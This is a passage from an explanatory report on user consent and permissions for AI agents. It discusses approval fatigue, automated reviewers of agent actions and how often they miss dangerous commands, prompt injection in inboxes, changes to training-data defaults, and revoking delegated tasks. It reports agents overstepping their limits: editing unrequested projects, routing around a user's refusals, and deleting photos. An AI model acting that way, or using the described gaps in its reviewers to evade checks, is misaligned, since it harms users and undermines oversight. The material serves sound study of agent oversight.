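Almost all of the 107 people (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access. About four in five were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment or when its access had clear limits. More than half would never give an agent sensitive data (62%), email or other personal information (59%), or full administrator rights (56%). Only 23% would never let an agent delete files, though 69% were reluctant to allow it. The interviews help explain this, since people cared whether they could undo an action as well as what kind of action it was. One interviewee was wary of deletion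 requests, preferred to do any justified deleting personally, and relied on backups to recover from mistakes.

These accounts come from volunteers describing their own behaviour, mostly with programming agents, so they are better evidence of which distinctions people find useful than of how often people apply them. Most settings pages lack two of those distinctions.

The first gap is between what an agent can access and what its task requires. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too without exceeding its permissions. In the survey, 67% of respondents said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, but a standing rule such as "may edit files in this folder" applies whatever the task is.

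Users also need a way to refuse a whole approach instead of a single action. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A rule about consequences works better here, because an agent forbidden to use one deletion tool may find another. "Delete nothing" covers both, provided the software recognises what they do as deletion.

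Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because people click "allow" when they are tired or in a hurry. This is a problem for any system that learns from past clicks. In Yan's safer version, the system could suggest a rule for a recipient after several approvals, but the user would have to confirm it.

### Filling the gap in "clean up my inbox"

Permissions cannot settle every decision, because the user's instructions have gaps. "Clean up my inbox" is an incomplete contract of the kind Craswell describes. Even if the user has set the trash tool to "allow", the agent still has to decide which messages count as clutter.

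Suppose 100 users give this instruction, and each has 2,500 old newsletters. Seventy want them in the trash, and thirty want them in a folder because they sometimes look things up. The instruction doesn't say which, and the agent could handle that in three ways.

If the default follows what most users would want, the agent trashes the newsletters. Seventy users are satisfied, and each of the other thirty suffers a loss, *h*. This loss is small if they notice in time to restore the messages, but it may be large if the mail service has already emptied the trash. The average loss per user is 0.3*h*.

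*The least power the task needs.* Under computer security's long-standing principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. The access required here depends on what "clean up" means, so the agent must also pick the reading that needs the least power, and it moves the newsletters to a folder. The thirty are satisfied, but the seventy have to empty the folder themselves. If we count this as a loss of 1 for each of them, the average loss is 0.7, whatever *h* is.

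The agent can ask the user, "Trash the newsletters or keep them in a folder?" If answering counts as a loss of 0.5 for every user, and one user in ten answers carelessly and gets the wrong result, the average loss is 0.5 + 0.03*h* + 0.07.

| Loss from a wrongly trashed inbox | Trash (majority) | Folder (least power) | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| *h* = 3 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
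| *h* = 20 | 6.00 | 0.70 | 1.17 |

With these numbers, the agent should follow the majority when *h* is below about 2.1, ask when it is between 2.1 and 4.3, and use the least power above that. When mistakes are serious, asking does worse than limiting the agent to the folder, because some people will approve the wrong thing. If Yan's participants are typical, the assumed rate of one careless answer in ten may be too low.

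Asking becomes much more useful when it takes less effort. If the effort of a question is set at 0.2 instead of 0.5, asking is the best choice for any *h* between 1 and about 14. One question about all the newsletters takes less effort than a prompt for each. Timing matters too. Thariq, the engineer in charge of Claude Code's tool for asking users questions, wrote that many people had complained about it holding up long jobs. He tried a change to reduce this, then conceded that the change should have been opt-in from the start.

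The least-power reading also limits the harm from prompt injection, in which a message contains hidden instructions meant for the agent. This is a risk in an inbox because much of the text comes from strangers. An agent that can only read messages and sort them into folders can't be tricked into forwarding the user's mail to someone else.

Limiting the agent to moving messages into a folder also works like a penalty default. After looking through the messages, the agent has a list of what it would delete that the user hasn't seen, and it has to show her that list before it can do more. So the best design probably combines two of the methods. The agent first moves the newsletters to a folder, which is easy to reverse, and then asks whether to trash them. The job doesn't stall while it waits, and the user answers with the list in front of her. She might notice that one of the 140 senders is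 her daughter's school. Few people will read 140 names, so the agent should put likely exceptions, such as senders she has written to, at the top.

Written out as a permission, the result would be:

| Limit | For "clean up my inbox" |
|---|---|
| Tool | Search and sort into folders without asking; trash only after showing the list; never send |
| Data | Newsletters more than 30 days old |
| Recipient | Nobody |
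| Amount | Pause after the first 200 messages, so that the user can check them |
| Time | Until this task is finished |

Only part of this fits on today's settings pages. Claude sets connector permissions by tool or category of tool, and ChatGPT sets them by level of risk and connected account. A user could block sending in Claude, but she would have to put the 30 days and the 200 messages in her instruction, where nothing enforces them. Progent, one of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, can apply rules to the details of a request as well as to the tool, so it could in principle check a message's age before the agent moves it. Somebody would still have to write that rule, and even with only four rules to write, most people in Yan's experiment chose "ask" for at least three.

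## Choosing between human approval and automated review

The "ask" rule that most of Yan's participants chose was also Claude Code's default until August 2026. Claude Code asked for approval before it changed a file or ran most commands. This is an opt-in rule applied to one action at a time, but a user who faces a hundred prompts a day may answer them with very little real consent.

### Approval fatigue

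Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to click through too many approvals stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from staff use of OpenAI's Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can work freely, and 720 needed approval to go outside it. A person spending five seconds on each request would need an hour to review all 720. OpenAI's automated reviewer refused seven of them. If all its decisions were correct, a person would have to read about 100 harmless requests to find one worth refusing.

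Even an attentive user may not understand what they are approving, because a prompt usually shows the command and not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The study examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fell into both groups). Incident reports leave out the prompts that worked, so they can't show how often human approval fails.

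Many users respond to the prompts by loosening the rule. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for June 2026:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. For 5% of users the rule covered every command, and for another 43% it was nearly as broad, such as anything beginning with "python".
- 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
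- 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

The first figure was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Trębacz and colleagues found the same "python" rule among a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff. The ask default was therefore slippery in Willis's sense, although no company had to persuade users to leave it because the prompts were reason enough.

### Anthropic changes the default

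Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a second model to review actions. Reading files and editing them in the working folder usually don't require review. For most other actions, the reviewer considers the user's request and the agent's proposed action, then allows or blocks the action. After a block, the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to approval prompts.

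Auto mode spread in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Anthropic offers auto mode as an opt-in preview on its Team plan |
| 10 July | Every Claude Code user can turn it on |
| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans start in auto mode |
| 28 September | Terminal and VS Code sessions start in it on every plan and provider |
| Late October | Anthropic starts to make it the default in most other Claude apps on individual and Team plans |

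When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called the existing ask-first default "purposefully conservative". Less than five months later, the company had replaced that default for most individual users. Hall (2026) reported the change in *PSA* on the day it took effect.

Users who had saved a different default kept it. Claude Code asked many of them once whether they wanted to switch, and left the setting alone if they declined. Everyone else got a notice, and their next session started in auto mode. The same switch applied to people who had never thought about the setting and to people who liked approving each action but hadn't saved that preference because it was already the default.

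Leaving auto mode takes one keystroke, Shift+Tab, but that changes only the current session. To start every terminal session with manual approval, a user has to edit a settings file.

Automated review at first remained opt-in for large business customers and for programmers who use Claude through the API or a cloud provider. Anthropic said this would give administrators time to assess the change. They had good reason to want that time, since one administrator's decision can affect hundreds of developers and the company's live systems. Some accounts also pay for the extra model calls that automated review needs, though Anthropic stopped charging individual and Team users for these calls in August. However, Team customers are also organisations, and they switched at the same time as individual users.

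Most Claude Code sessions no longer require that opt-in. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes auto mode as the starting mode in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, if the software is up to date and the model supports it. Organisations set up for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start with manual approval, and any administrator can turn auto mode off. Runs started by a script, with nobody present to answer a prompt, also begin in manual mode, where the software refuses any action that would have needed approval. Anthropic let some of these runs start in auto mode from 29 September, but later versions reversed that.

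The October change also affects people who don't program. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists automatic approval as the default in the browser's Cowork panel. A person on an individual plan who types "clean up my inbox" may now start with automated review instead of approving each action, as Anthropic's instructions for connectors had described.

### What the approval rates show

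Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate does not by itself show that users approve requests out of fatigue, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which does not get tired, approves about 99%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a job, which is good evidence that they read plans and don't simply agree to everything. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design, and Claude Code's menu includes "No, keep planning" for this purpose. The rejection rate therefore doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

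### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated reviewer.

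The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the reviewer blocked 89%. Anthropic also counted the commands that only one of them caught, and simple subtraction fills in the rest:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the reviewer would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer caught alone. Another 110, about one in ten, got past both. The testers were no better at catching what the reviewer missed (6 of 116) than at catching what it blocked (137 of 937), so a tired person is a poor backup for the reviewer.

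Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue, but part of the drop could be because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. That explanation would not apply if Anthropic chose at random when to show the dangerous command.

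Fatigue within a session also can't explain why testers missed five in six commands near the beginning. They may have already had the habit of clicking "yes", failed to understand the commands, or not cared much about a project that wasn't theirs. If the main problem is that people don't understand the commands, asking for their approval less often will help only a little.

The most serious reason to doubt that the result applies to real work is that the testers had nothing at stake. A developer may recognise a folder name in her own project and know that it holds the only copy of something. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual, and a developer has had months to get used to the prompts, not one session. Real users might do better or worse than 13.6%, but they would have to do far better to reach 89%.

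The reviewer's 89% score is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, which Anthropic doesn't give for the experiment. A reviewer that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. The nearest figure comes from Gusto, a payroll software company, where about 10% of sessions included a block. Blocks there were fairly rare, but the figure doesn't show how many were mistakes. Anthropic was also testing its own product. If the dangerous commands were the kind it had designed the reviewer to stop, the score would be lower on the more unusual accidents that happen in real work.

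Whether the change helps a particular user depends on how she was working before. Suppose the experiment's rates hold in practice, and compare three users when an agent attempts a dangerous command:

| User | Chance it runs under her old habits | Chance it runs under automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt and catches 95% | 5% | 11% |
| Performs like the testers | 86% | 11% |
| Has turned the checks off | 100% | 11% |

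The first user is more than twice as safe with manual approval and is the most likely to resent the change. The third gains the most, but the new default alone doesn't switch her mode, because the software keeps the mode she chose and at most prompts her once to reconsider. Users with very broad "python" rules get more protection if they start in auto mode, which suspends those rules while it is on.

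### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity grade of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

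Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

This avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but the sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was still optional then, and the people who chose it may have been more experienced or had better backups. The manual group probably also included users whose broad rules let commands run without a prompt, so some of the harm in those sessions would be due to the rules rather than to inattention.

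The percentages also leave out how often the safety system flagged each kind of session. Suppose it flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto sessions. There would then be 6.3 harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and 7.2 in auto mode. Auto mode looks worse once its sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged, which is plausible because it lets the agent work for longer and a long session has more chances to go wrong. Auto mode also gets more work done, so harm per finished task might be the fairer measure. Anthropic could settle which mode does worse per session by publishing the number of sessions behind each percentage.

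### Evidence from elsewhere

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Yan's comparison is hardly a replication, because it looked at overreach, which is often harmless. But the people who had to approve every action in that comparison stopped most of the overreach, which suggests that people can review a short list of plainly described requests.

Yan also cites AmPermBench, a benchmark on which automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far when the user's instructions were deliberately ambiguous. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it also warned that the reviewer may allow risky actions if the user's intent is unclear. Most everyday instructions are at least a little unclear. If a user says only "clean up my inbox," the reviewer has no more information than the agent about whether she still wants her old newsletters.

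OpenAI released its equivalent, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. A separate agent answers the approval requests that would otherwise go to the user. After the seven refusals in the snapshot, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that Auto-review reduces interruptions roughly 200-fold overall.

OpenAI also tested the reviewer on invented cases in which an agent went too far, such as by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible, and it refused 90.3% of them. That is close to Anthropic's 89%, though the cases differed and each company was testing its own product. To check for false alarms, OpenAI gave the reviewer requests that its staff had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. But if the staff had approved requests without reading them carefully, this agreement is weak evidence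 of good judgment.

Anthropic made automated review the default for customers who had not chosen a setting. In May 2026, OpenAI's developer documentation still named the user as the default reviewer in Codex, so automated review was opt-in. OpenAI's internal practice was closer to Anthropic's. The sample configuration in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* turns Auto-review on for staff and requires Codex to stay in its sandbox. Both companies therefore trusted automated review with their own code.

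### Whose decision is it?

OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". On this view, the rules about what needs approval stay the same and only the reviewer changes. Others would say that the user's approval was a form of consent, and that a model can't consent for the user, just as a secretary can't consent to surgery for her employer.

The case for the first view starts from what users want. Someone who asks an agent to fix a program wants it fixed without damage. She doesn't want to judge 720 requests, and the tester study suggests she would judge most of the dangerous ones wrongly. A reviewer that stops those commands serves her wishes better than her own approvals do. Anthropic says that if she tells Claude "don't push", meaning don't send her changes to a shared copy of the code, the reviewer will also block that action until she lifts the restriction.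 Any "ask" or "deny" rules she has written remain in force. People who know the product well seem to like working this way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others did. They also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising its work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

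The opposing case begins with the fact that Anthropic wrote the list of what the reviewer blocks and allows. By default, the reviewer generally lets Claude push changes to a project's main branch, the version that everyone else builds on, though many teams would want a person to check them first. It may also block Claude from sending confidential data outside the organisation even if the user asks, and she then has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Some users would find the first rule too loose or the second too strict, but the provider sets both rules.

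The reviewer also checks mainly for damage, rather than for actions the user didn't want. Claude Code in auto mode normally lets edits inside the working folder run without review, so it might not have stopped the unrequested changes to other projects that one interviewee described to Salerno and colleagues. Manual approval would at least have given the user a chance to object. Anthropic notes that auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the user has fewer chances to say what she meant.

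Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because agents that run for hours do more work and use more of the product. It reports that auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though the users who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about protection and the other about consent. If the tester study is even roughly right, automated review protects most people better than their own approval decisions do. But the reviewer's approval isn't evidence that the user agreed to an action. She can agree to let a model decide under the provider's policy, and whether she has done so depends on how she came to be using automated review.

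In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) writes that he turned auto mode on himself in June, knowing what it did and accepting that any mistake would be his. After 14 August, he writes, the setting also applied to "everyone who never thought about it". By Barnett's standard, Vonk consented, and so did anyone who read and understood the notice and carried on. A user who dismissed the notice unread did not consent, even if auto mode made her safer.

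A company could estimate how many users fall into the last group by asking a sample of users, a week after the change, "Will Claude ask you before it deletes a file?" It could also have asked every user to choose. Anthropic asked only those who had saved a different default, whose preferences it already knew.

### Between asking about everything and asking about nothing

An agent can save its questions for actions the user can't undo. In Claude Code, the reviewer by default blocks the agent from permanently destroying files that existed before the session, and the agent then finds another way or asks. A user can also write an "ask" rule that forces a prompt for a particular command, even in auto mode. But the rule matches the command as written, so the user has to guess in advance which commands will be dangerous.

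If an agent sends fewer prompts, each one can tell the user more. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should show whether the user could recover from the action. "Deletes the customer table; no backup exists" is easier to judge than a line of code. Clear prompts matter because the testers did badly even when they were fresh. If they get only seven requests a day but still can't understand them, they may approve most of the ones they should reject.

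Users seem most willing to put effort into approving a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude studies the project and proposes changes, and normally can't edit anything until the user agrees. She can then approve each edit herself or let auto mode handle the individual steps. The plan is more binding in the older version of Claude's browser panel, where it names the websites Claude will use and Claude has to ask before visiting any others. In the newer Cowork panel, Claude skips this step and may only ask a question or two before it starts.

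A plan can't cover what the agent has yet to discover. A user may approve "remove duplicate files" before either of them knows that two of the duplicates are different drafts of a contract. The agent should therefore ask for approval of a revised plan when it finds something that would change the user's decision.

Hard limits don't depend on anyone paying attention. According to its permissions guide, Claude in Chrome may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete messages in any mode. A second group of actions, including changing permission settings and entering sensitive information on a website, needs the user's explicit approval in every mode. The drawback, as with other mandatory rules, is that they also bind people who would sensibly choose otherwise. A user who wants Claude to buy a train ticket has to make the payment herself. For other work with real consequences,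 such as sending messages in her name, Anthropic advises her to watch closely and review what Claude does, or to return to manual approval.

A company can combine these designs in one product. For a programming agent, it might divide the actions like this:

| Kind of action | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | The agent, which keeps a record | Editing a file that has earlier versions saved |
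| Risky but recoverable | The automated reviewer | Restarting a test server |
| Irreversible but sometimes wanted | The user, who sees what she would lose | Deleting a database |
| Never part of the job | Nobody, because the software refuses | Transferring money |

The division works only if the software puts each action in the right row, and it will sometimes be wrong. Nick Davidov's agent mistook the folder of family photographs for a separate, empty one, so a rule requiring it to ask before an irreversible loss would not have made it ask. Where possible, the company should make deletions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days. That would have protected the photographs despite the agent's mistake.

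## Changing a default and withdrawing consent

When a company changes a default, it changes what its existing users' inaction means. If someone left a training setting alone because it was off, and she does nothing after the company turns it on, her chats start going into training.

### Two changes of training default

GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, announced on 25 March 2026 that it would start training models on individuals' use of Copilot, its coding assistant. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) set the start for 24 April and let users opt out. Anthropic had announced its own policy change on 28 August 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). It planned to apply the change from 28 September, then moved the date to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

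| | GitHub Copilot | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 days | 41 days, after the extension |
| Screen | An announcement, and a setting under "Privacy" | A pop-up with the training switch already on |
| If an existing user does nothing | Training may start on 24 April | She must choose after 8 October to keep using Claude |
| Earlier choices | An earlier opt-out from data collection still counts | Existing users choose again |
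| Data covered | Copilot interactions from 24 April | New or resumed chats and coding sessions |
| Retention | No period stated | Up to five years if she allows training, 30 days if not |

GitHub counts the code around the cursor, comments, file names and the structure of a project as Copilot interactions, along with typed questions. It doesn't train on private code "at rest", meaning code stored on the site. But Copilot reads private code while a programmer works on it, and GitHub may train on what Copilot reads unless she has opted out. GitHub is open about having chosen the words "at rest" deliberately, but a hurried reader could easily think that her private code is excluded.

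GitHub was right to keep earlier opt-outs, but doing so protects only people who had already refused to let it collect this data for product improvements. A user who left that older setting alone may have been happy for GitHub to measure how well Copilot worked, and may never have thought about training. GitHub now treats her failure to opt out of the older setting as consent to training.

Anthropic used a pop-up to ask everyone who kept using Claude whether it could train on their chats, and the pop-up's design drew criticism. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* (2025) describes a prominent black "Accept" button and a small training switch that was already on. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* explains that to refuse, a user had to turn the switch off and then press "Accept". BGR calls this very easy, which was true for users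 who noticed the switch.

The Decoder overstated the change when it wrote that anyone who did not opt out by the deadline would be allowing Anthropic to use their chats. A user who never answered couldn't keep using Claude after the deadline, and the new policy didn't apply to old chats that nobody reopened. GitHub's change, by contrast, could apply to a programmer who had heard nothing about it. Anthropic could have removed the main objection to its method by showing the same pop-up with neither answer selected, which would have required one extra tap from people who agreed.

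### When carrying on counts as agreeing

Under California law, a company that wants to bind users to new terms must notify them, and they must do something that shows they agree. In two 2026 decisions, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reached opposite results on whether continuing to use the service was enough on its own to show agreement.

Tile makes small trackers that people attach to keys and bags. In October 2023, it emailed its account holders a link to new terms and said that anyone who used its apps from 26 November would be agreeing to them. Two women who alleged that stalkers had tracked them with Tile devices later joined a lawsuit against the company. One had found the email in her spam folder when she looked for it in January 2024, and the other never knew that Tile had sent it. In *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held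 that both had agreed to the new terms by using the app afterwards. The court reasoned that users who register an email address should expect updates there, and that this email had a clear subject line and an obvious link. But the judges criticised Tile for not also showing a pop-up at the next visit, and they declined to hold that a mass email is always enough notice.

The woman who never saw the email had downloaded the app to search for her alleged stalker's tracker. Few people would call that agreeing to a contract, but the legal test is objective and depends on what a reasonable company would infer from her conduct, whatever she knew or meant. Under Barnett's standard, she had not consented, because silence counts as consent only when the person knows the rule.

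Thermo Fisher sent its employee Scott Rickes four emails about an agreement to settle disputes by arbitration and gave him 45 days to opt out. Its records didn't show that he had opened any of the emails. In *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific, Inc.* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that letting the deadline pass and continuing to work did not count as agreeing, because "silence alone does not constitute assent".

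The Rickes decision doesn't mention the Tile decision, although Tile couldn't show that the second woman had opened its email either. The difference may be that Tile had said using the app would count as acceptance, and both women then used it, while Rickes just went on doing his job. Neither decision sets a precedent, and both concern arbitration clauses, so they are only a rough guide to training. A programmer who received a clear email from GitHub and kept using Copilot would be in much the same position as the Tile users. She would have a better argument that she hadn't agreed if the company had announced the change only on its blog. A company that has a record of the user clicking "Accept" has the easiest case, at least on whether the user agreed to the terms.

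A contract can bind the user and still break a promise the company made to her earlier. In a February 2024 post, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warned companies against loosening their privacy rules through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment". They gave AI training as an example and wrote that such a change may be unfair or deceptive. The agency had already brought two such cases. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, the company behind "Hooked on Phonics", with changing its policy so it could share customers' data without telling them or getting their consent. In 2023 it made a similar allegation against a genetic testing company.

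GitHub and Anthropic both announced their changes openly and applied them mainly to later use. Resumed chats are the awkward case, because Anthropic's policy covers "resumed chats" and seems to include the older messages in them. Suppose a Claude user told the chatbot about a miscarriage in 2024, when the default was no training, and reopens the conversation in 2026 to ask one more question. If she pressed "Accept" without noticing the training switch, she has released for training something she wrote under the old promise. Anthropic could avoid this by training only on messages written after the change, or by asking her when she reopens the chat.

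In a newer FTC case, a company allegedly broke its privacy policy without changing it. In March 2026 the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas settled FTC allegations that OkCupid had broken its privacy promises by giving Clarifai, an AI company, access to users' photos and locations. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OkCupid had "no business relationship" with Clarifai, although OkCupid's founders had invested in it. The settlement prohibits OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting their privacy policies. It imposed no financial penalty and came more than ten years after the data was shared, so it is unlikely to deter a company that badly wants training data.

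Connecticut's rules are more specific. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) requires a company to get consent before it uses personal data for a material new purpose that is neither reasonably necessary to nor compatible with the purposes it disclosed. The relevant section took effect in July 2026. One consideration is what the consumer could reasonably expect when the company collected the data, so the company cannot create that expectation later with a new policy. A company that kept shopping lists from its recipe app to reorder groceries would probably need consent to train a general chatbot on them. A company that trains its coding assistant on users' code to improve the assistant's suggestions can more easily argue that the purposes are compatible.

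For retroactive changes, the act also requires a company to give notice and a reasonable opportunity to withdraw consent to different uses of data it already holds. Withdrawing consent must be at least as easy as giving it, and the company must stop processing within 15 days. Privacy notices must state whether the company collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models.

### What withdrawal can undo

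Withdrawing consent is harder for a trained model than for a newsletter, which a company can stop within fifteen days. When Meta began training on European users' public posts in May 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority told users that they could object at any time, but that a late objection would apply only to future training. Hamburg Data Protection Authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explains that, with current technology, nobody can remove the influence of data from a model already trained on it. An objection also doesn't cover photos of a person on other people's accounts.

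Anthropic's training setting has the same limit, so a delay of a day or two can matter. Suppose a Claude user with the setting on sends a message on 1 March, and Anthropic starts training runs on 1 April and in September. If she turns the setting off on 31 March, neither run uses her message. If she waits until 2 April, only the September run excludes it.

"Withdrawing" can mean at least four things, and a company may offer some without the others:

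- *It stops collecting new data for training.* Both companies promise this.
- *It stops using what it has stored.* Anthropic promises this for future runs. GitHub's position is less clear. Its notice promises to stop collecting "from that point forward", while its announcement excludes interaction data "from users who opt out". A programmer who opts out in June can't tell from those two phrases whether GitHub may still train on what it collected in May.
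- *It deletes the stored copies.* According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted chat leaves the company's back-end storage within 30 days, with exceptions such as legal requirements and chats flagged for breaking its rules. Turning the training setting off is a promise not to use old chats in future training, which is not the same as a promise to delete them. GitHub users can ask for deletion separately.
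- *It removes the data's influence from finished models.* Neither company offers this.

The second promise matters most in the weeks after a default changes. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users object to training. Forty opt out before the change and another 60 in the two months after it. The company then starts its first training run. If opting out also covers stored data, the run contains data from 300 objectors. If it only stops new collection, the run contains data from 360. The company could protect the same 60 people by promising to wait until the two months end before training on any data collected during them, and then to exclude the data of everyone who has opted out.

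Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a finished model behave as if it had never learned from certain data. The reliable method is to retrain the model without the data, which is far too expensive to do for each person who objects. Cheaper methods adjust the finished model until it no longer produces the unwanted material, but a model that has stopped repeating a fact when asked directly can still reveal it when asked another way. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys research that includes an attack that recovers "erased" knowledge through step-by-step reasoning, and a position paper that calls the field's benchmarks weak measures of progress. Unlearning can also create a privacy problem, because someone who compares the model before and after may be able to infer what the company removed. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) cites work on this risk and on detecting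 traces of unlearning in a model's answers. Researchers also disagree about what "unlearning" should cover, as the title of *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) suggests. A user who withdraws consent is usually asking the company to remove the data's influence on the model, which hiding an answer does not do.

A company can always delete the whole model. After the OkCupid settlement, Clarifai confirmed that it had deleted about three million users' photos and the facial-recognition models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). This remedy is realistic for a specialised model built on data the company should never have had. No company will scrap a general chatbot because one user withdraws consent, so practical protection for that user has to come before training starts.

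### Stopping an agent that has already begun

Withdrawing an agent's permission doesn't undo what the agent may already have done, such as sending data or passing on part of the job. It can still seem easier than withdrawing consent for training data, because the user can see the agent working and tell it to stop. When Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code, for instance, a user who disliked it could switch back at once.

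Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a three-day workshop at which 30 experts discussed such problems. In one example, an agent shares a user's address with a restaurant provider, fails to get a table, and moves on to another provider, but the first still has the address. They also warn that if the user revokes consent partway through a job, a second agent may carry on as though the consent were still valid. These are experts' predictions, and the workshop didn't measure how often either happens.

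The two problems can occur in a single booking. In this invented version, a woman called Ana wants dinner near her home:

1. At 18:00 Ana asks her agent to book a table for four. She mentions that one friend has a nut allergy.
2. At 18:02 the agent sends her address, her phone number and the allergy to one restaurant's booking service, which has no table.
3. At 18:03 the agent hands the job to a second agent, run by a booking company. It passes on the same details and permission to pay a £40 deposit.
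4. At 18:05 the second agent sends the details to three more restaurants.
5. At 18:06 Ana changes her mind and presses "stop". Her own agent halts.
6. At 18:12 one of the three restaurants offers a table. The second agent knows nothing about Ana's decision, so it pays the deposit and makes the booking.

Ana's stop button ended her agent's session, but it did nothing about the job that the agent had already given away.

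She could also disconnect the agent from her accounts. When she first connected her calendar, the calendar service issued a token, a string of characters that the agent's software sends with each request. If she revokes the token, the service is supposed to refuse it. But some services accept short-lived tokens without checking whether they've been revoked, so the agent can keep its access until the token expires, often within an hour. Revoking the calendar token also wouldn't stop the deposit, because the second agent has its own way to pay.

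To stop the deposit, Ana's agent has to send a cancellation to the second agent, which has to check for one before it pays. The booking company could build in this check by making the payment fail unless Ana's permission is still valid. As a backup, the permission could expire after five minutes, so that it would have ended at 18:08 even if the cancellation had never arrived. Relying on a short expiry alone is less convenient, because if Ana had still wanted dinner, the second agent would have had to request a new permission at 18:12.

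GitHub similarly promises that a user's opt-out will stay attached to any data it shares with affiliates for training. Ana's agent would have to attach her limits to the job in the same way, and every company that receives the job would have to respect them. If each company confirmed that it had stopped, the agent could tell Ana "The booking company has stopped" instead of just "Stopped".

Cancelling cannot erase her address from the four restaurant services that have it. Her agent could have avoided most of that disclosure by asking for "a table for four within a mile of the station" and sending her phone number only to the restaurant that had a table. The agent also shared a friend's nut allergy, though nobody had asked the friend. Jenkins and colleagues note that consent isn't always individual, and that bystanders may have no dealings with the agent. The agent could have told the restaurants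 what they needed to know by asking only whether each kitchen could cater for a nut allergy, without attaching a name.

The agent may also have saved the address or the allergy in its memory. Deleting a saved note is much simpler than removing data from a trained model, but Jenkins and colleagues point out that an agent's stored experiences can be hard to separate from the information it needs to keep working. If the agent has concluded from the booking that Ana likes places near the station, deleting her address may not remove that conclusion. A memory page should therefore show what the agent has inferred as well as what she told it.

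### Asking again

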